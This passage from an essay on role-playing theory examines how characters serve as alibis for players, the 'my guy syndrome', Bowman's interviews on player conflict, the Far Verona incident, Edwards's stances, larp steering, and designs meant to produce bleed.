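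The journalist Lizzie Stark, in *Performing the Real*, credits two Danish larp designers, Bjarke Pedersen and Jonas Trier Knudsen, with popularising the word "alibi" among larpers. Montola used it in 2010 for the way the magic circle lets people do things they ordinarily wouldn't. Hugaas, who cites Montola, calls alibi a social contract in which players agree, perhaps without noticing, not to hold each other accountable for what their characters do. He adds that it should not give anyone "carte blanche".

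In *Alibis for Adult Play*, Deterding (2018) defines alibi more broadly and more precisely, as an account of someone's motives that "deflects negative inference" from what they do to who they are. The account need not be true or spoken aloud, as long as it makes denial plausible. For example, a father who builds a model railway with his child can be seen as giving the child his time, so nobody has to conclude that he still wants to play with trains, though he may very much want to.

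Adults often need an excuse for playing at all, because play looks irresponsible. Deterding mentions a video-game workshop for older French women who insisted among themselves that they played for pleasure. Outside the workshop, they either kept quiet about their playing or had a careful explanation ready. Once people have an excuse to play, the game supplies further excuses for what they do in it. Two people tangled on a Twister mat can both say the rules put them there, so neither has to admit to enjoying it.

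Hugaas's contract excuses more than Deterding's account does. If players have agreed not to hold each other accountable, the woman who played the rival has no grounds for complaint. If an alibi only stops her from inferring that the man is cruel, she can accept that he isn't and still want an apology, as she might from a stranger who trod on her foot. Deterding's account fits better with how people treat accidents and jokes elsewhere, and it is consistent with Hugaas's own warning.

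### Permission, blame and shame

An alibi can give a player permission to act, protect her from other people's judgement, and protect her from judging herself. Writers on role-playing tend to treat these as the same thing, but a player can have one without the others.

A character gives the player permission before they act. In Jason Morningstar's party larp *Ghost Court*, which Stark describes, people take ghosts to court. Anyone who seriously wanted to sue a ghost would worry their friends, but in the game a shy accountant can argue passionately for a poltergeist's right to haunt a kitchen. The same alibi protects him from the others' judgement afterwards, because they don't conclude that he believes in poltergeists.

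Hugaas suggests that alibi also protects players from their own judgement by lowering "identity defence", the unconscious resistance people put up when something threatens their picture of themselves. For example, a gentle woman who plays a tyrant needn't ask herself whether she is turning into one each time she gives an order. Hugaas thinks this may be one reason role-playing offers so much room for personal growth.

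The man who lay awake ashamed of the chancellor's joke did not excuse himself, even though the game had let him make it and several people had praised the scene. Montola found the same pattern among players of very harsh freeform games, and explained their discomfort as cognitive dissonance, which people feel when they act against their usual view of themselves. The designers wanted this discomfort, and gave the characters little detail so that players couldn't use them as an excuse. It is also common for a player to have a clear conscience while everyone else at the table is furious.

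### Masks, hats and experience points

Stark owns a Mexican wrestler's mask, and sometimes puts it on to bellow at her husband that he must clean the kitchen or suffer the consequences. He doesn't take the threat seriously, though he may pretend to. He knows who is under the mask, so it signals that she is playing. Deterding describes masks that work as disguises. At Punchdrunk's immersive theatre productions, he saw masked audience members lose many of their inhibitions, and he thinks masks help because they leave people visible but not identifiable.

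A disguise protects people by hiding who they are, whereas an alibi protects them even when everyone knows who they are, because everyone agrees that blaming them would be a mistake. Larpers usually know one another's faces, so a larp costume works mostly as an alibi, like the mask in Stark's kitchen.

A player can also get an alibi from how the group assigns characters. Stark imagines a larp that needs a serial killer. The other players might be suspicious of someone who asked for the part. But if they all draw characters from a hat, anyone who drew the killer would have had to play that role, so the others can't infer anything about the player from the character's murders.

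A character excuses only what the role requires. Suppose the organisers of a court larp write the chancellor as a cruel man and assign him to a player. The other participants can't then infer anything about the player from the chancellor's cruelty. But if the player jokes about a rival's weight, the organisers probably didn't write that joke. He chose to mock her body when he could have mocked her debts, her ancestors or her poetry. That choice is weak evidence about him, since he may only have been short of ideas.

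Rules and rewards can supply an alibi too. Indie Game Reading Club's *I'm Just Playing My Character* compares two selfish characters played by the same person. One, a thief in *Dungeons & Dragons*, stole from the group's treasure and abandoned his companions when they got into trouble. This went badly in the story and among the players. The other was a teenage delinquent in *Masks*, a game about young superheroes, where much the same behaviour was welcome.

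The blogger looks for an explanation in what a game rewards, what its genre leads people to expect, and its "holding environment", meaning the premise, ties and responsibilities that everyone works within. *Masks* gives the delinquent what the blogger calls permission, by rewarding her for breaking rules and setting her among adults she is bound to resent. A game that awards experience points for killing monsters likewise gives its players an excuse to be violent, whether or not its designer meant it to. But nothing in the *Dungeons & Dragons* game had prepared the others for a companion who robbed them, so the thief, in the blogger's words, had to beg forgiveness.

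The written rules matter less here than what the group accepts. Deterding points out that strong distress after a game breaks the ordinary norms of leisure, yet Nordic larpers may value a larp for causing it. A scene that one group meets specifically to play could end another group's friendship. Even within one group, people who agreed to the same game can differ about what kind of event they agreed to. The guests at the royal court had all agreed to intrigue and sharp tongues, but probably not to remarks about each other's real bodies.

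### What an alibi can't undo

An alibi affects what people infer about a player, so at most it can cancel a conclusion such as "you are cruel", not what happened to the other person. The woman on the train may be quite sure that the man who played the chancellor is kind, but she still heard a roomful of people laugh at her weight. A player whose character is trapped in a dark cellar may really be frightened, and in a larp, touching a character also means touching the player.

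A participant Bowman interviewed for her study of conflict had punched another player during a game. The participant's character had discovered a secret affair, which hurt the player as well as the character. The participant was in character at the time, but the punch left a bruise "that lasted for weeks", and the sense of betrayal took months to fade.

Bowman returns to the problem in an essay By Night Studios published for players of vampire larps. She writes that alibi gives players "some measure" of freedom from responsibility for what their characters do. Many of these players rely on the motto "in-character does not equal out-of-character". In Bowman's view, the motto often leaves anyone who is hurt to deal with it alone. Like the word "bleed", it can make a player's anger look like the player's problem alone. Bowman wants the whole group to share responsibility for how its games affect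 people.

Deniability can be useful, though. Deterding notes that teasing lets people voice serious grievances while everyone saves face. Tom may never have dared to raise the broken window with Anna except through a wounded climber. But the same ambiguity would let him hurt her on purpose and then deny it, and she couldn't tell from his words alone which he was doing.

### "It's what my character would do"

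Role-players call the overuse of alibi "my guy syndrome". A player steals from the group, starts a fight or wrecks a plan, and answers every complaint with "it's what my guy would do". The name spread through online forums. By 2014 it was common enough in posts and blogs that someone on a question-and-answer site for role-players asked exactly what it meant.

One answer repeated a confession from an early forum discussion. In a *Star Wars* game, a player whose character was a demolitions expert proposed to blow up the villain's ship from outside. A second player had been looking forward to a lightsabre duel, and a third wanted to find out what the villain was planning. The first player replied that blowing up the ship was what "my guy" would do. The others grumbled, agreed that it was, and let it happen. The heroes won and the campaign ended. Some of the group even called it good role-playing,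 but everybody, including the game master, had a miserable time.

The alibi in this story worked perfectly. Nobody thought badly of the player, and the player felt no responsibility, so nobody stopped to ask whether they wanted the ship to blow up.

BattleMaster Wiki's *My Guy Syndrome*, written for players of an online game, defines the syndrome as the belief that being true to a character matters more than other people's fun, and in some cases more than one's own. In its example, a ruler is fighting a war that is no longer fun. Her player agrees that it isn't, but he won't end it because the character hates the enemy and would never give up. The wiki treats persistent offences as a breach of the game's social contract.

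The standard reply is that the player invented the character and makes all of its decisions. A personality also rarely determines what someone will do next. The demolitions expert could have stayed in character while suspecting a trap, saving the explosives for later, or refusing to blow up a ship that a friend was about to board. A player who says "it's what my character would do" has usually picked one of several things the character might do.

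However, some players argue that a character who always finds a reason to do what suits the group is hardly a character, and that a rebel who never rebels when it would hurt the group is a rebel in name only. The blogger at Indie Game Reading Club gives a small example from *Masks*. The group was building up a shared pool of points before a battle, and the delinquent announced that she wasn't there to support the team. This annoyed a player who wanted the team to fight efficiently, though that player lost only a few points and got a scene in return. The blogger defends the choice as morally and aesthetically consistent, which is a good defence in a game about teenagers who struggle to get along.

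Staying true to a character also leaves players more choice than people think. About twelve years after the question-and-answer exchange, Ashkuri posted a link to it on a forum for text-based online role-playing and asked whether it still applied there. In that thread, *My Guy Syndrome*, one player remembered often thinking that a conservative character "would NEVER" do something, and then asking whether the "never" was fun for anyone. It sometimes was, as when a scandalised father trailed after his wild children, but mostly it wasn't, and over time the player let the characters mellow, hoping to keep their conservative core. People with firm principles sometimes bend, and a character who does so can be more convincing than one who repeats the same refusal for years.

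Another player in Ashkuri's thread thought that most people now know better than to use the phrase openly. This player more often saw something subtler, with people making socially hostile choices and refusing to back down from their character's principles. That is harder to deal with because nobody offers an excuse for the others to challenge.

Another, kinder explanation comes from the older forum discussions. Some players have spent years with game masters who overrode their decisions or punished them for trusting anyone in the story. Their character is the only thing they control, so they use it to resist and then blame the character. Nobody has tested this, but it would explain why lectures about responsibility often fail. Such a player might respond better to being asked what they want from the game.

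### What thirty role-players told Bowman

Bowman conducted the fullest study of these quarrels. Between February 2011 and January 2012, she interviewed thirty role-players, twenty from the United States and ten from Europe, by email, over Skype or in person. She found them through a talk at the Nordic larp conference, requests for participants on Facebook and message boards, and her own friends and acquaintances. Eighteen of the thirty had also run games.

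She deliberately chose people with long experience and asked them directly for examples of conflict, and not everyone commented on every subject. Her counts therefore show that something happens but give little indication of how often, and she warns against treating them as rates.

Eight participants described a tendency to avoid, distrust or attack a character because they disliked the player. Eight had seen people take out their everyday frustrations in a game. Four described players who attacked someone's character to upset that person, and two said such players were disappointed when the person didn't react. Their disappointment shows that they were using their own character as an alibi, since a player who only wanted to harm another character would have been satisfied.

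In the worst case, a player in a vampire game took revenge on a former lover by using the actions that characters take between sessions to carry out an unwelcome fantasy of abuse against that person. Bill Maxwell, the game master, threw the player out. Other players, including Maxwell's brother, stayed angry about it for fifteen years.

Other players also sometimes refused to accept the alibi. Stef Howsare received death threats after her vampire character staged a coup and became prince, although vampire games encourage that kind of play. She knew the threats weren't serious but was still in shock. Ben Mandall argued with a player who refused to believe that his feelings were separate from his character's. Bowman observes that nobody can be sure how immersed another person is, so anyone who says "it's what my character would do" may meet with suspicion, deserved or not.

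Bowman's interviews also suggest why an alibi is stronger among people who know each other. Brandi Dunn recalled that when she was new to a large vampire larp organisation, she assumed people were like their characters, because the characters were all she knew of them. But if Anna has seen Tom carry a neighbour's shopping upstairs every week, seeing him play a ruthless mercenary once won't change her opinion of him. Fourteen of Bowman's participants recommended getting to know other players outside the game.

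They disagreed about how seriously to take hurt feelings. Three thought players should laugh and not take game events too seriously, while six worried about people who use "it's just a game" to avoid dealing with problems. Twenty-one advised the people in conflict to talk it out as themselves. Ten said organisers should remove a player who is at fault, at least temporarily, but Bowman notes that many groups, particularly in America, dislike excluding anyone and tolerate bad behaviour for a long time.

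### Far Verona

Klein and Voorhees studied *Far Verona*, a live-streamed science-fiction game series with an audience of thousands. The episode of 24 March 2020 ended with a mechanic, Rocket, sexually assaulting a robot, Johnny. Adam Koebel, a well-known designer, was the game master and played Rocket. A player whom Klein and Voorhees call EE played Johnny. A week later Koebel announced a break, which became permanent. His friendship with EE also ended.

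Klein and Voorhees transcribed the scene and analyzed it turn by turn using ethnomethodology, a sociological approach that examines how people make themselves understood from moment to moment through words, pauses, gestures and tone.

Johnny was damaged, and Rocket offered to repair him in a back room. Another character, Haley, didn't want him to go alone, so Johnny invited her along. Koebel began to describe Rocket's reaction to this, then stopped and asked for a die roll to see how much Johnny noticed, though no rule required one. Based on the result, Koebel ruled that Johnny had missed Rocket's intentions. EE then had Johnny tell Haley that he knew this mechanic and could trust him. EE knew more than Johnny did, but playing fairly meant ignoring that knowledge.

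In the back room, Rocket stood too close to Johnny and complimented him. EE answered brightly in Johnny's voice and turned the conversation back to the repairs. When Rocket touched Johnny's face, EE had Johnny pat Rocket's hand and thank him like a friend. Then she said that Johnny was taking a step back, and pushed her own chair away from the computer. Koebel played Rocket as flustered and trembling.

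Speaking as herself, EE then said that Johnny had probably never been programmed to respond to romance or recognise attraction. Koebel joked that Johnny hadn't been programmed to drive a car either, and that this was a day of "exciting new feelings". Back in character, EE had Johnny tell Rocket that he wasn't "thirsty", slang for sexual interest that Koebel had used earlier in the episode when talking as himself. Koebel went ahead with the assault, narrating it to "you", and ended the episode before any of the players could respond within the story.

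In a video a week later, Koebel apologised and said that "we" had missed the usual conversation about themes and limits at the start of the campaign. Three months later, he also pointed to the unrehearsed nature of live streaming. EE said the scene had felt premeditated. She had recently told Koebel that she wanted Johnny to be able to say no to more people.

Klein and Voorhees argue that Koebel recognised the refusals and disregarded them. Their best evidence is Rocket's embarrassment, because Koebel could hardly have played a man embarrassed by a rejection without noticing the rejection. They compare this with earlier research by Celia Kitzinger and Hannah Frith on sexual refusals. People mostly say no indirectly, and others mostly understand them, so demanding an explicit "no" puts the burden on the person at risk.

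A defender of Koebel could answer that indirect refusals mean less in a role-playing game, because characters often resist things their players are enjoying, as the customer did in the Dark Poetry Café. A game master who stopped whenever a character looked uncomfortable would end scenes that the players wanted to continue.

This serious difficulty comes from alibi itself. If players understand that a chancellor's insult isn't the player's insult, then a robot's "no" isn't necessarily the player's "no" either. In *Far Verona* the players had even agreed on a code word, "help", in case Johnny got into danger. But the word was meant for the characters, and Haley was in another room, so it was no use to EE when she needed help as a player.

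But the ambiguity was a reason to ask EE what she wanted, which would have taken Koebel a few seconds. The ambiguity also shrank with every turn. EE made the remark about Johnny's programming as herself, not as Johnny, and another player was visibly rolling her eyes. Klein and Voorhees base their case on what Koebel could see and how he reacted. They don't claim to know his intentions, which a transcript couldn't reveal.

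"It's what my character would do" is weakest as an excuse when a game master uses it. A player's character at least has a history that the others know. As game master, Koebel controlled Rocket, the room, when to call for a die roll and when the episode ended. He could have had Rocket take the hint, had a customer knock on the door, or let the repair work. EE could only act through Johnny or stop the show, and Klein and Voorhees think the audience made stopping harder. They doubt the usual safety tools would have rescued her, since those also depend on somebody refusing openly.

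### Judging an alibi

When a player says "it was only my character", the others can ask whether the people affected had agreed to this sort of event, what it did to them outside the story, and what else the character could plausibly have done.

The delinquent's player in *Masks* has a good excuse. Her group had chosen a game about difficult teenagers, and her refusal to help made another player somewhat less effective. Helping the team would have made her a different character. The demolitions expert's player has a weaker excuse, though nobody was hurt, because the other players had said what they wanted and there were half a dozen good reasons to leave the ship intact. The excuse fails in *Far Verona* whether we consider what the players had agreed to, the harm done, or the other choices available.

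Howsare's character excuses the coup, because players of a vampire game have signed up for betrayal and vampires are expected to scheme. The people who sent the death threats may have been truly upset, but that doesn't mean she wronged them. If any real distress were enough to defeat an alibi, players could be blamed whenever their characters' deaths, breakups or election wins upset someone.

The chancellor's case is harder to judge. The guests had agreed to insults, and the man playing him may not have thought about how this one would affect the woman. If so, his alibi is fairly good for the first joke, but it would be much worse for a second. By then he would have seen her face change and would know that he may have hurt her and not just her character, and the chancellor has plenty of other things at court to insult.

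## How do players decide what their characters do?

The man who played the chancellor had perhaps two seconds to choose an insult. He may have considered what would amuse the chancellor or what would make the room laugh, or he may have spoken without thinking. In the 1990s, tabletop players on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, began to name these ways of approaching a character, which they called stances. Larpers later added the term "steering" for guiding a character for reasons the character doesn't share.

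### From Usenet to The Forge

*FAQ* (Krishnaswami, 1996), a glossary for one of these groups, credits the first list of stances to two of the group's members, Kevin Hardwick and Sarah Kahn. In the in-character stance, a player tries to be her character and feel his emotions. In the actor stance, she focuses on portraying him convincingly for the others at the table. In the author stance, she shapes him from outside, for instance by making him a member of a hated tribe because she thinks the game will be more interesting that way. In the audience stance, she watches the game and judges whether it gives her what she wants.

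In the discussion that followed, Kahn pointed out that characters presumably go to the bathroom, but hardly any players act it out. Kahn counted leaving it out as an author's decision because no character could make it. Kahn's example of the audience stance was a player who laughs at a scene that her character doesn't find funny. John Kim, another member, described a detective who is beating up a suspect when a colleague tosses him a gun. The detective's player, thinking as an author, might have him fumble the catch so that the gun lands within the suspect's reach.

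Kim complained that these four categories make every game look like a film. He proposed others for players who care more about the fictional world than about a story, such as the scholar, who wants to know how the world works, and the tourist, who wants to look around. Kahn replied that such lists describe what people enjoy, whereas her and Hardwick's categories were meant to describe the point of view from which people follow the game. The two are different, but they were easy to confuse because the glossary defined each stance as a player's "primary interest".

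Most people now use the definitions of the stances that Ron Edwards gave in *GNS and Other Matters of Role-Playing Theory* (2001). He wrote the essay for The Forge, an online forum about independent role-playing games, because he thought most role-players he met were "tired, bitter, and frustrated" and needed better words for what they wanted. Edwards, an experienced player, warned that the essay was only "What Ron Thinks", and he offered no data to support the stances.

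Edwards defines a stance as the way a person decides what a character does. This leaves little room for the audience stance, since an audience decides nothing, and he doubted that it existed. He also changed the meaning of "actor". On Usenet, an actor performed for the other players, but in Edwards's actor stance, a player decides using only what the character would know and perceive. She doesn't need to perform, and she can say either "I draw my sword" or "he draws his sword", because the choice of pronoun doesn't affect the stance.

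The audience stance is worth keeping when studying bleed, because the man who was ashamed of the chancellor's joke judged it from that stance, much like Kahn's laughing player.

### A knight and his prisoner

Suppose that Petra plays a knight, Sir Odo, in a tabletop game. Sir Odo has caught a raider, who surrenders and begs for his life. He believes that the raider killed his brother, but he has sworn never to harm anyone who surrenders. Petra knows that somebody else was the killer, because the game master revealed it in a scene that Sir Odo missed. She now has to decide what Sir Odo does.

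In actor stance, Petra sets aside what she learned from the other scene. She asks what a grieving man who takes his oaths seriously would do if he held his brother's killer prisoner. She decides that his grief would outweigh his oath, so Sir Odo kills the prisoner. Another player could reason just as carefully and spare him. Actor stance limits the reasons Petra may use, but she still has to decide how much the oath matters to Sir Odo compared with his brother's death.

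In author stance, Petra decides for reasons of her own and then gives Sir Odo a motive. Another player, Daniel, has been looking forward all evening to questioning a captured raider. Petra wants him to have his scene, so she lets the raider live and announces that Sir Odo has remembered the oath on his character sheet. The Christian Gamers Guild's *Faith in Play 67* (2023) describes author stance as a blend, in which the character does what the player wants and the player invents reasons why the character would choose it.

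If Petra doesn't bother with a motive, she is in what Edwards calls pawn stance. Perhaps she just wants the points the game awards for ransoms. She says "I take him prisoner" and asks what's next, treating Sir Odo as a piece on a board. Edwards doesn't consider this bad play, and suggests that it keeps a player's options open in a competitive game.

In director stance, Petra decides something about the world that Sir Odo has no power over. She might say that a bell begins to ring at the abbey up the hill, and that by local custom nobody may shed blood until it stops. In *Dungeons & Dragons*, the game master normally supplies such facts, while in a game like *Dream Askew* any player may supply them. Edwards thought that game masters use stances too, but he left that discussion for later.

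Petra could also have decided to kill the prisoner in author stance, because she likes the idea of a knight who murders a man and learns a week later that he was innocent. She would then say, "I kill him. He killed my brother," as she might in actor stance. Daniel can't tell from her words which stance she used. Asking her afterwards may not settle it either, since a player in author stance has already prepared a good explanation of what the character was thinking. This would be a problem for anyone studying how often players use each stance.

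Edwards adds that players shift between stances frequently, often without thinking. Within five minutes, Petra might drag the raider off his horse in a fury that is entirely Sir Odo's (actor stance), notice Daniel leaning forward and decide to spare the man (author stance), add the abbey bell because the scene seems to need it (director stance), and then say a prayer for the dead brother with a lump in her throat (actor stance again).

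Calling somebody "an actor-stance player" therefore makes little sense, except as shorthand for a habit. Edwards also separated stances from players' overall goals in a game. The essay takes its initials from the three goals he names: gamism (competition), narrativism (producing a story with a theme) and simulationism (exploring an imagined world or person for its own sake). A competitive player might spend most of a session in author stance and then, he writes, "slam into Actor stance" for a key scene.

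Players may still clash if their usual stances conflict with what the others expect, according to a summary of Forge theory in the magazine The Escapist. Daniel may think Petra killed the prisoner to spite him, when she was only ignoring everything Sir Odo didn't know, including Daniel's hopes for the evening. Edwards mentions the opposite complaint, in which some groups tell a player off for considering how intense a later confrontation might be, because the character couldn't have considered it.

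### Steering in a larp

*The Art of Steering* (2015), an essay by Montola, Stenros and Eleanor Saitta, is about how larpers make decisions. A player steers when she deliberately influences what her character does for her own reasons rather than the character's, while remaining in character. *2015 Knudepunkt Book*, a New Zealand larper's notes on the volume that contains the essay, gives two examples. One character leaves a conversation because his player needs the toilet, and another joins a conversation because her player is bored and hopes to find some plot. According to these notes, Montola, Stenros and Saitta think that players steer all the time, whether they admit it or not, and that steering is an essential skill.

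At a table, Petra can go to the bathroom while her character, Sir Odo, stands in the road with his sword raised. In a larp, Sir Odo leaves when she does, so he needs a reason to go. Kahn's players could skip such moments, but larpers share one body with their characters. The more physical activity a larp involves, the more often the player's physical needs affect what the character does. First Person Scholar's *Immersion into LARP* describes *1942*, a larp about a Norwegian village under German occupation, in which the villagers caught their own fish. A player with numb fingers has good reason to stop fishing, but their character may be hungry enough to continue.

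In a larp version of the knight's decision, Petra stands in a muddy field on Friday evening with a foam sword, while Oskar, who plays the raider, kneels in front of her. A dozen people are watching. She has needed the toilet for an hour, and she can see that Oskar is shivering and has one knee on a stone. She knows that if the raider dies now, Oskar will have two days of larp left and nobody to play. She also thinks that a trial on Saturday would give twenty people something to do.

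None of this means anything to Sir Odo. Petra lowers the sword and says, "Put him in the cellar. The bishop can listen to him beg tomorrow." Then she stalks off towards the toilets in the house.

This looks a lot like author stance. Petra decided for her own reasons and gave Sir Odo a motive, contempt. But at the table she could have stopped to ask Daniel what he wanted, thought for a minute, and explained the knight's reasoning aloud. In the field she has to decide while Oskar is pleading with her, and the others have to work out Sir Odo's motive from what he says and does. If he let the raider go without a word, which would be the larp version of pawn stance, everyone watching would have to make sense of it for themselves.

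*Steering for Better Roleplay*, by the larp group Dystopia Rising Texas, lists "coherence" next to steering among the terms its players should know. Coherence means roughly that a character makes sense. It is harder to repair in a larp than at a table, where Petra could add ten minutes later that Sir Odo had been thinking of his oath.

Steering can also be slower and less distinct than a decision at a table. Petra might let Sir Odo drift across the camp for half an hour towards some newcomers who have nobody to talk to. On the way he stops to inspect a horse and scold a squire, and he might well have done both anyway. Edwards's scheme sorts single decisions, so it doesn't describe this very well.

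Director stance, however, mostly disappears. Petra can't make an abbey bell ring by saying so. At best, she can point at Oskar's hand, shout "That's my brother's ring!" and hope that he hides the hand behind his back.

### Good and bad steering

Players can use steering to share a larp more fairly. Mike Pohjola, whose article on steering appears in the same 2015 volume, found that plot monopolisation had spoiled one run of *The Monitor Celestra*, a larp aboard a destroyer. According to the New Zealand notes, Eirik Fatland and Montola thought the same run had worked. Players who hold all the secrets can steer towards sharing them by having an officer leave a letter lying about or confide in the cook.

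But players also monopolise plots by steering. A character who has no business in the captain's cabin can find a reason to be there every time something happens. A player can steer towards someone she fancies, or use a remark she overheard at breakfast to unmask a spy. The technique is the same in each case, and only the player's reason and the effect on everyone else matter.

One rough guide is whether Petra would mind telling the other players her reason afterwards. She can happily tell Oskar that she spared him because he looked cold, but she would find it much harder to say that Sir Odo executed him because Oskar got the part she wanted.

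Ink and Shield's *Self Steering* encourages players to steer for their own enjoyment. It treats a character as a tool for taking part in an activity, unlike a character in a novel, and says a player who isn't having fun should steer towards what works for her. This is a sensible cure for my guy syndrome when the player herself is the one it harms. It is less helpful if the organisers wrote the character, or if Petra would love to carry out an execution and Oskar would hate to be executed on the first night.

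### When the player doesn't notice her own reasons

Suppose that Oskar is also Petra's former boyfriend, and that Sir Odo kills the raider. Petra sincerely believes she chose this because of the knight's grief. If her old quarrel with Oskar made the difference, this was bleed-in. As in steering, something from Petra's life changed what Sir Odo did, but she didn't know it, so she couldn't consider whether it was a good reason.

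To Petra, the killing would have felt like a decision in actor stance, which Edwards defines as using only the character's knowledge and perceptions. She can probably set aside a fact, such as the name of the real killer, but not a mood she hasn't noticed. A player's report that she did only what her character would have done is therefore weak evidence that her own thoughts and feelings didn't influence the decision.

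Petra could also be mistaken about her reasons while steering. She might deliberately have the raider killed, believing she is doing it for the sake of drama, when a death seems more dramatic to her than a trial only because of the quarrel.

Dystopia Rising Texas tells its players that steering can make them more aware of bleed. This is plausible, though the group offers it as advice, not as a finding. A player who often asks herself whether a reason for acting is hers or her character's might notice a grudge. Petra, for example, could ask whether Sir Odo would have killed a raider played by a stranger.

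Even when Petra is angriest, she pulls her blow so that the foam sword lands lightly on Oskar's shoulder, though her character, Sir Odo, would have struck as hard as he could. Every larp fight depends on players holding back like this, often while feeling strong emotion. Their restraint is better evidence than anyone's testimony that players still use their own judgement while in character. If Petra can control how hard Sir Odo strikes, she can usually also control whether he strikes at all.

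Petra's judgement may still miss things. Harviainen and colleagues think that when bleed combines with immersive play, a player's personality in the game is in a "highly undefinable, volatile state". Petra can take perfect care of Oskar's shoulder and, in the same movement, have the raider killed out of spite.

### The case for steering less

Pohjola and other players who put immersion first have reason to distrust managing a character this way. Edwards took immersion to mean feeling "possessed" by the character, and thought it went with decisions that are incompatible with author or director stance. He didn't know whether actor stance leads to the feeling or results from it. In either case, Petra would struggle to feel overcome by Sir Odo's grief while working out how many hours of larp Oskar has left.

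Harviainen and colleagues make a similar point about rules, which often hinder immersion by reminding players that what they are doing isn't real. They also observe that immersion rises and falls during a larp anyway. A quick thought about the toilet may interrupt Petra's immersion for a minute without affecting the rest of her weekend.

Steering affects the other players' immersion too. If everyone in the camp knows that nobody will kill a character on Friday, because that would ruin somebody's weekend, Oskar has nothing to fear when he kneels in the mud. Sir Odo's mercy means little if Petra was never going to let him do anything else. Steering for drama can therefore easily reduce it. Some people also come to a larp to discover what a man like Sir Odo would do, and they can't if they have already chosen the most exciting outcome.

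Organisers can take over some of the management before play begins. If they have a second character ready for anyone who dies early, Petra can let Sir Odo kill the raider without worrying about ruining Oskar's Saturday. Players need to steer more in a larp built around a central plot than in one without. Harviainen and colleagues note that when there is such a plot, players who do only what seems logical for their characters may derail the story for everyone.

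The immersionist position also allows steering. Pohjola's article in the 2015 volume is called *Steering for Immersion in Five Nordic Larps*, and the New Zealand larper was amused that an immersionist had provided such a good practical example of the skill. If people at the feast keep chatting about football, for instance, Petra might send Sir Odo to keep vigil in the chapel, so that she can grieve for his brother undisturbed and not have to think about steering again for an hour.

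On this view, players should steer early and rarely. That is good advice for anyone tempted to arrange a better story, but it works poorly for physical problems such as the stone under Oskar's knee. Petra should notice the stone even when she is deep in Sir Odo's grief.

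## How do designers make a game produce bleed?

Mike Pohjola would probably have objected to Petra's reasons for sparing the raider. His manifesto for Finland's Turku School defined role-playing as immersion in "an outside consciousness". He called this *eläytyminen*, which means thinking, feeling and experiencing through the character. Players who agreed with him could take a vow of ten rules. They promised to ignore everything outside the game, including any wish to entertain the others or help a beginner, and to play as the game master wanted, even if that meant spending the whole game "alone in a closet without anyone ever finding out".

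*As Larp Grows Up* (Gade, Thorup and Sander, 2003) reprinted Pohjola's manifesto with comments. Thorup had often heard the joke that in a Turku larp, all the players sit in separate closets and meet nobody, but are very much immersed. Gade wrote that "Turku" was almost a curse in Denmark. Pohjola had partly provoked this reaction by calling competitive and story-led play inferior and by borrowing his closing call to revolution from the *Communist Manifesto*.

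By 2003 Pohjola thought that role-players broadly accepted his ideas, or at least considered them before rejecting them. He was judging his own ideas, but Gade, who disliked the tone, also thought the theory worth building on. According to mssv, Pohjola had softened on some points by 2025, when the Oslo conference held a panel for the manifesto's twenty-fifth anniversary.

Pohjola wrote before anyone spoke of bleed, but he wanted something like it. He hoped that people who had lived as somebody else would see themselves differently afterwards. His method might well help, since a player who has felt a character's grief all weekend has more of it to carry over into ordinary life. But a player who followed it perfectly would have no thoughts of her own during the game, so she couldn't feel ashamed of her character's actions until afterwards.

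### The bomb shelter

Designers can help players become immersed by removing whatever reminds them that they are playing. In the 2008 collection *Playground Worlds*, Montola and Stenros call the ideal of complete physical surroundings the "360° illusion". Every object is what it appears to be, so nobody has to pretend that a stick is a sword. The setting can still be fantastical, such as a village with a dragon god, as long as it is complete and follows its own logic.

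One example is *Ground Zero*, which Jami Jokinen and Jori Virtanen ran three times in Turku between 1998 and 2001. They turned the basement of a youth centre into a bomb shelter for a version of the Cuban missile crisis that ends in nuclear war. The twenty players of the 2001 run began preparing three months ahead. Players cast as families worked out their relationships, people met to watch films from 1962, and everyone held a barbecue in character the evening before. In the morning a siren sent them into two rooms with a radio, and the news got worse all day. Towards half past five, hidden speakers shook the floor and walls, the electricity failed and the radio went silent. The characters stayed there until a soldier knocked the next morning. The players could have walked out at any time, although the doors were locked in the story.

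Heidi Hopeametsä studied thirteen accounts that players of this run wrote for the organisers in the week after it. One player was terrified by the explosion and no longer felt any division between player and character. Another player's voice broke while reading a psalm aloud. The player then decided that the character would find faith, because otherwise nobody would believe that such a tough man had been so moved. This was a decision in author stance, yet the player remembered having few thoughts from outside the game. Even when the illusion is very complete, players may manage their characters more than they remember.

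Hopeametsä called this a "positive negative experience", one that people find distressing at the time but value afterwards. Two players mentioned crying days later. A third read about the victims of Hiroshima, felt completely depressed, and thanked the organisers for a great game. Nobody complained about being frightened. But the players wrote these accounts under their own names to the people who had built the shelter, and seven of the twenty accounts are missing.

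### A car made of four chairs

Vi åker jeep, the collective that popularized the word "bleed", tried to move players emotionally with almost no props. Tobias Wrigstad, one of its members, explains that four chairs represent a car in a jeepform game. A pen becomes a bouquet when the player who hands it over mentions yellow roses. If the woman who receives it snaps it in two, everybody understands, and somebody can later hold one half to another character's throat as a knife.

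This keeps the story moving, because a carefully built bomb shelter can't become another place. Wrigstad also thought that ordinary relationships affect players more than spectacle does. He considered a scene with a bullied, suicidal teenage daughter much more powerful than one with a boatload of orcs. Some designers have since removed even more. In the 2022 larp *Superrealism*, the players don't speak and music drives the story. Lukka, Bowman and Baird, its designer and two of its players, describe their experience of it in *Losing and Finding Oneself*.

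Jeepform designers want players to stay aware of themselves. Wrigstad describes the story as a way of affecting the players through their characters, and he is also willing to affect the characters through the players. He suggests opening a window to chill the room for an arctic scene, and asks whether a game master can use the fact that two players are a couple. Pohjola's players, by contrast, vowed to shut out such real-world influences.

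### Nowhere to hide

Montola's 2010 study examined two games from the collective. Wrigstad's *Gang Rape* (2008) has three scenes: the events leading to a rape, the rape itself and its aftermath. During the rape scene, the players only describe what happens and don't touch each other. Wrigstad meant the game partly as a comment on how hard it is to get convictions for this crime in Sweden. *The Journey* (2010), by Fredrik Axelzon, follows a man, a mother, a daughter and a stranger through a ruined world. The stranger takes the mother as his lover in return for protecting the group. Later he kills the daughter, and they eat her to survive.

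The characters in Wrigstad's game have so little detail that the players must invent what the attackers say and do, and afterwards they know that it came from them. They also have to choose a time and place for the crime that they can relate to. Someone who sets it in a flat like one he has lived in will draw on his memories of that flat, and may think of the scene when he next visits a similar one. In *Fat Man Down* (2009), a game by Fredrik Berg Østergaard, the organisers cast the fattest man in the group as a fat man whom the others torment. Østergaard built the whole game around mocking a real person's body, which the chancellor's player had done on the spur of the moment. He intended it to be harder on the tormentors than on their target. One person who had played it declined to be interviewed by Montola because of a bad experience.

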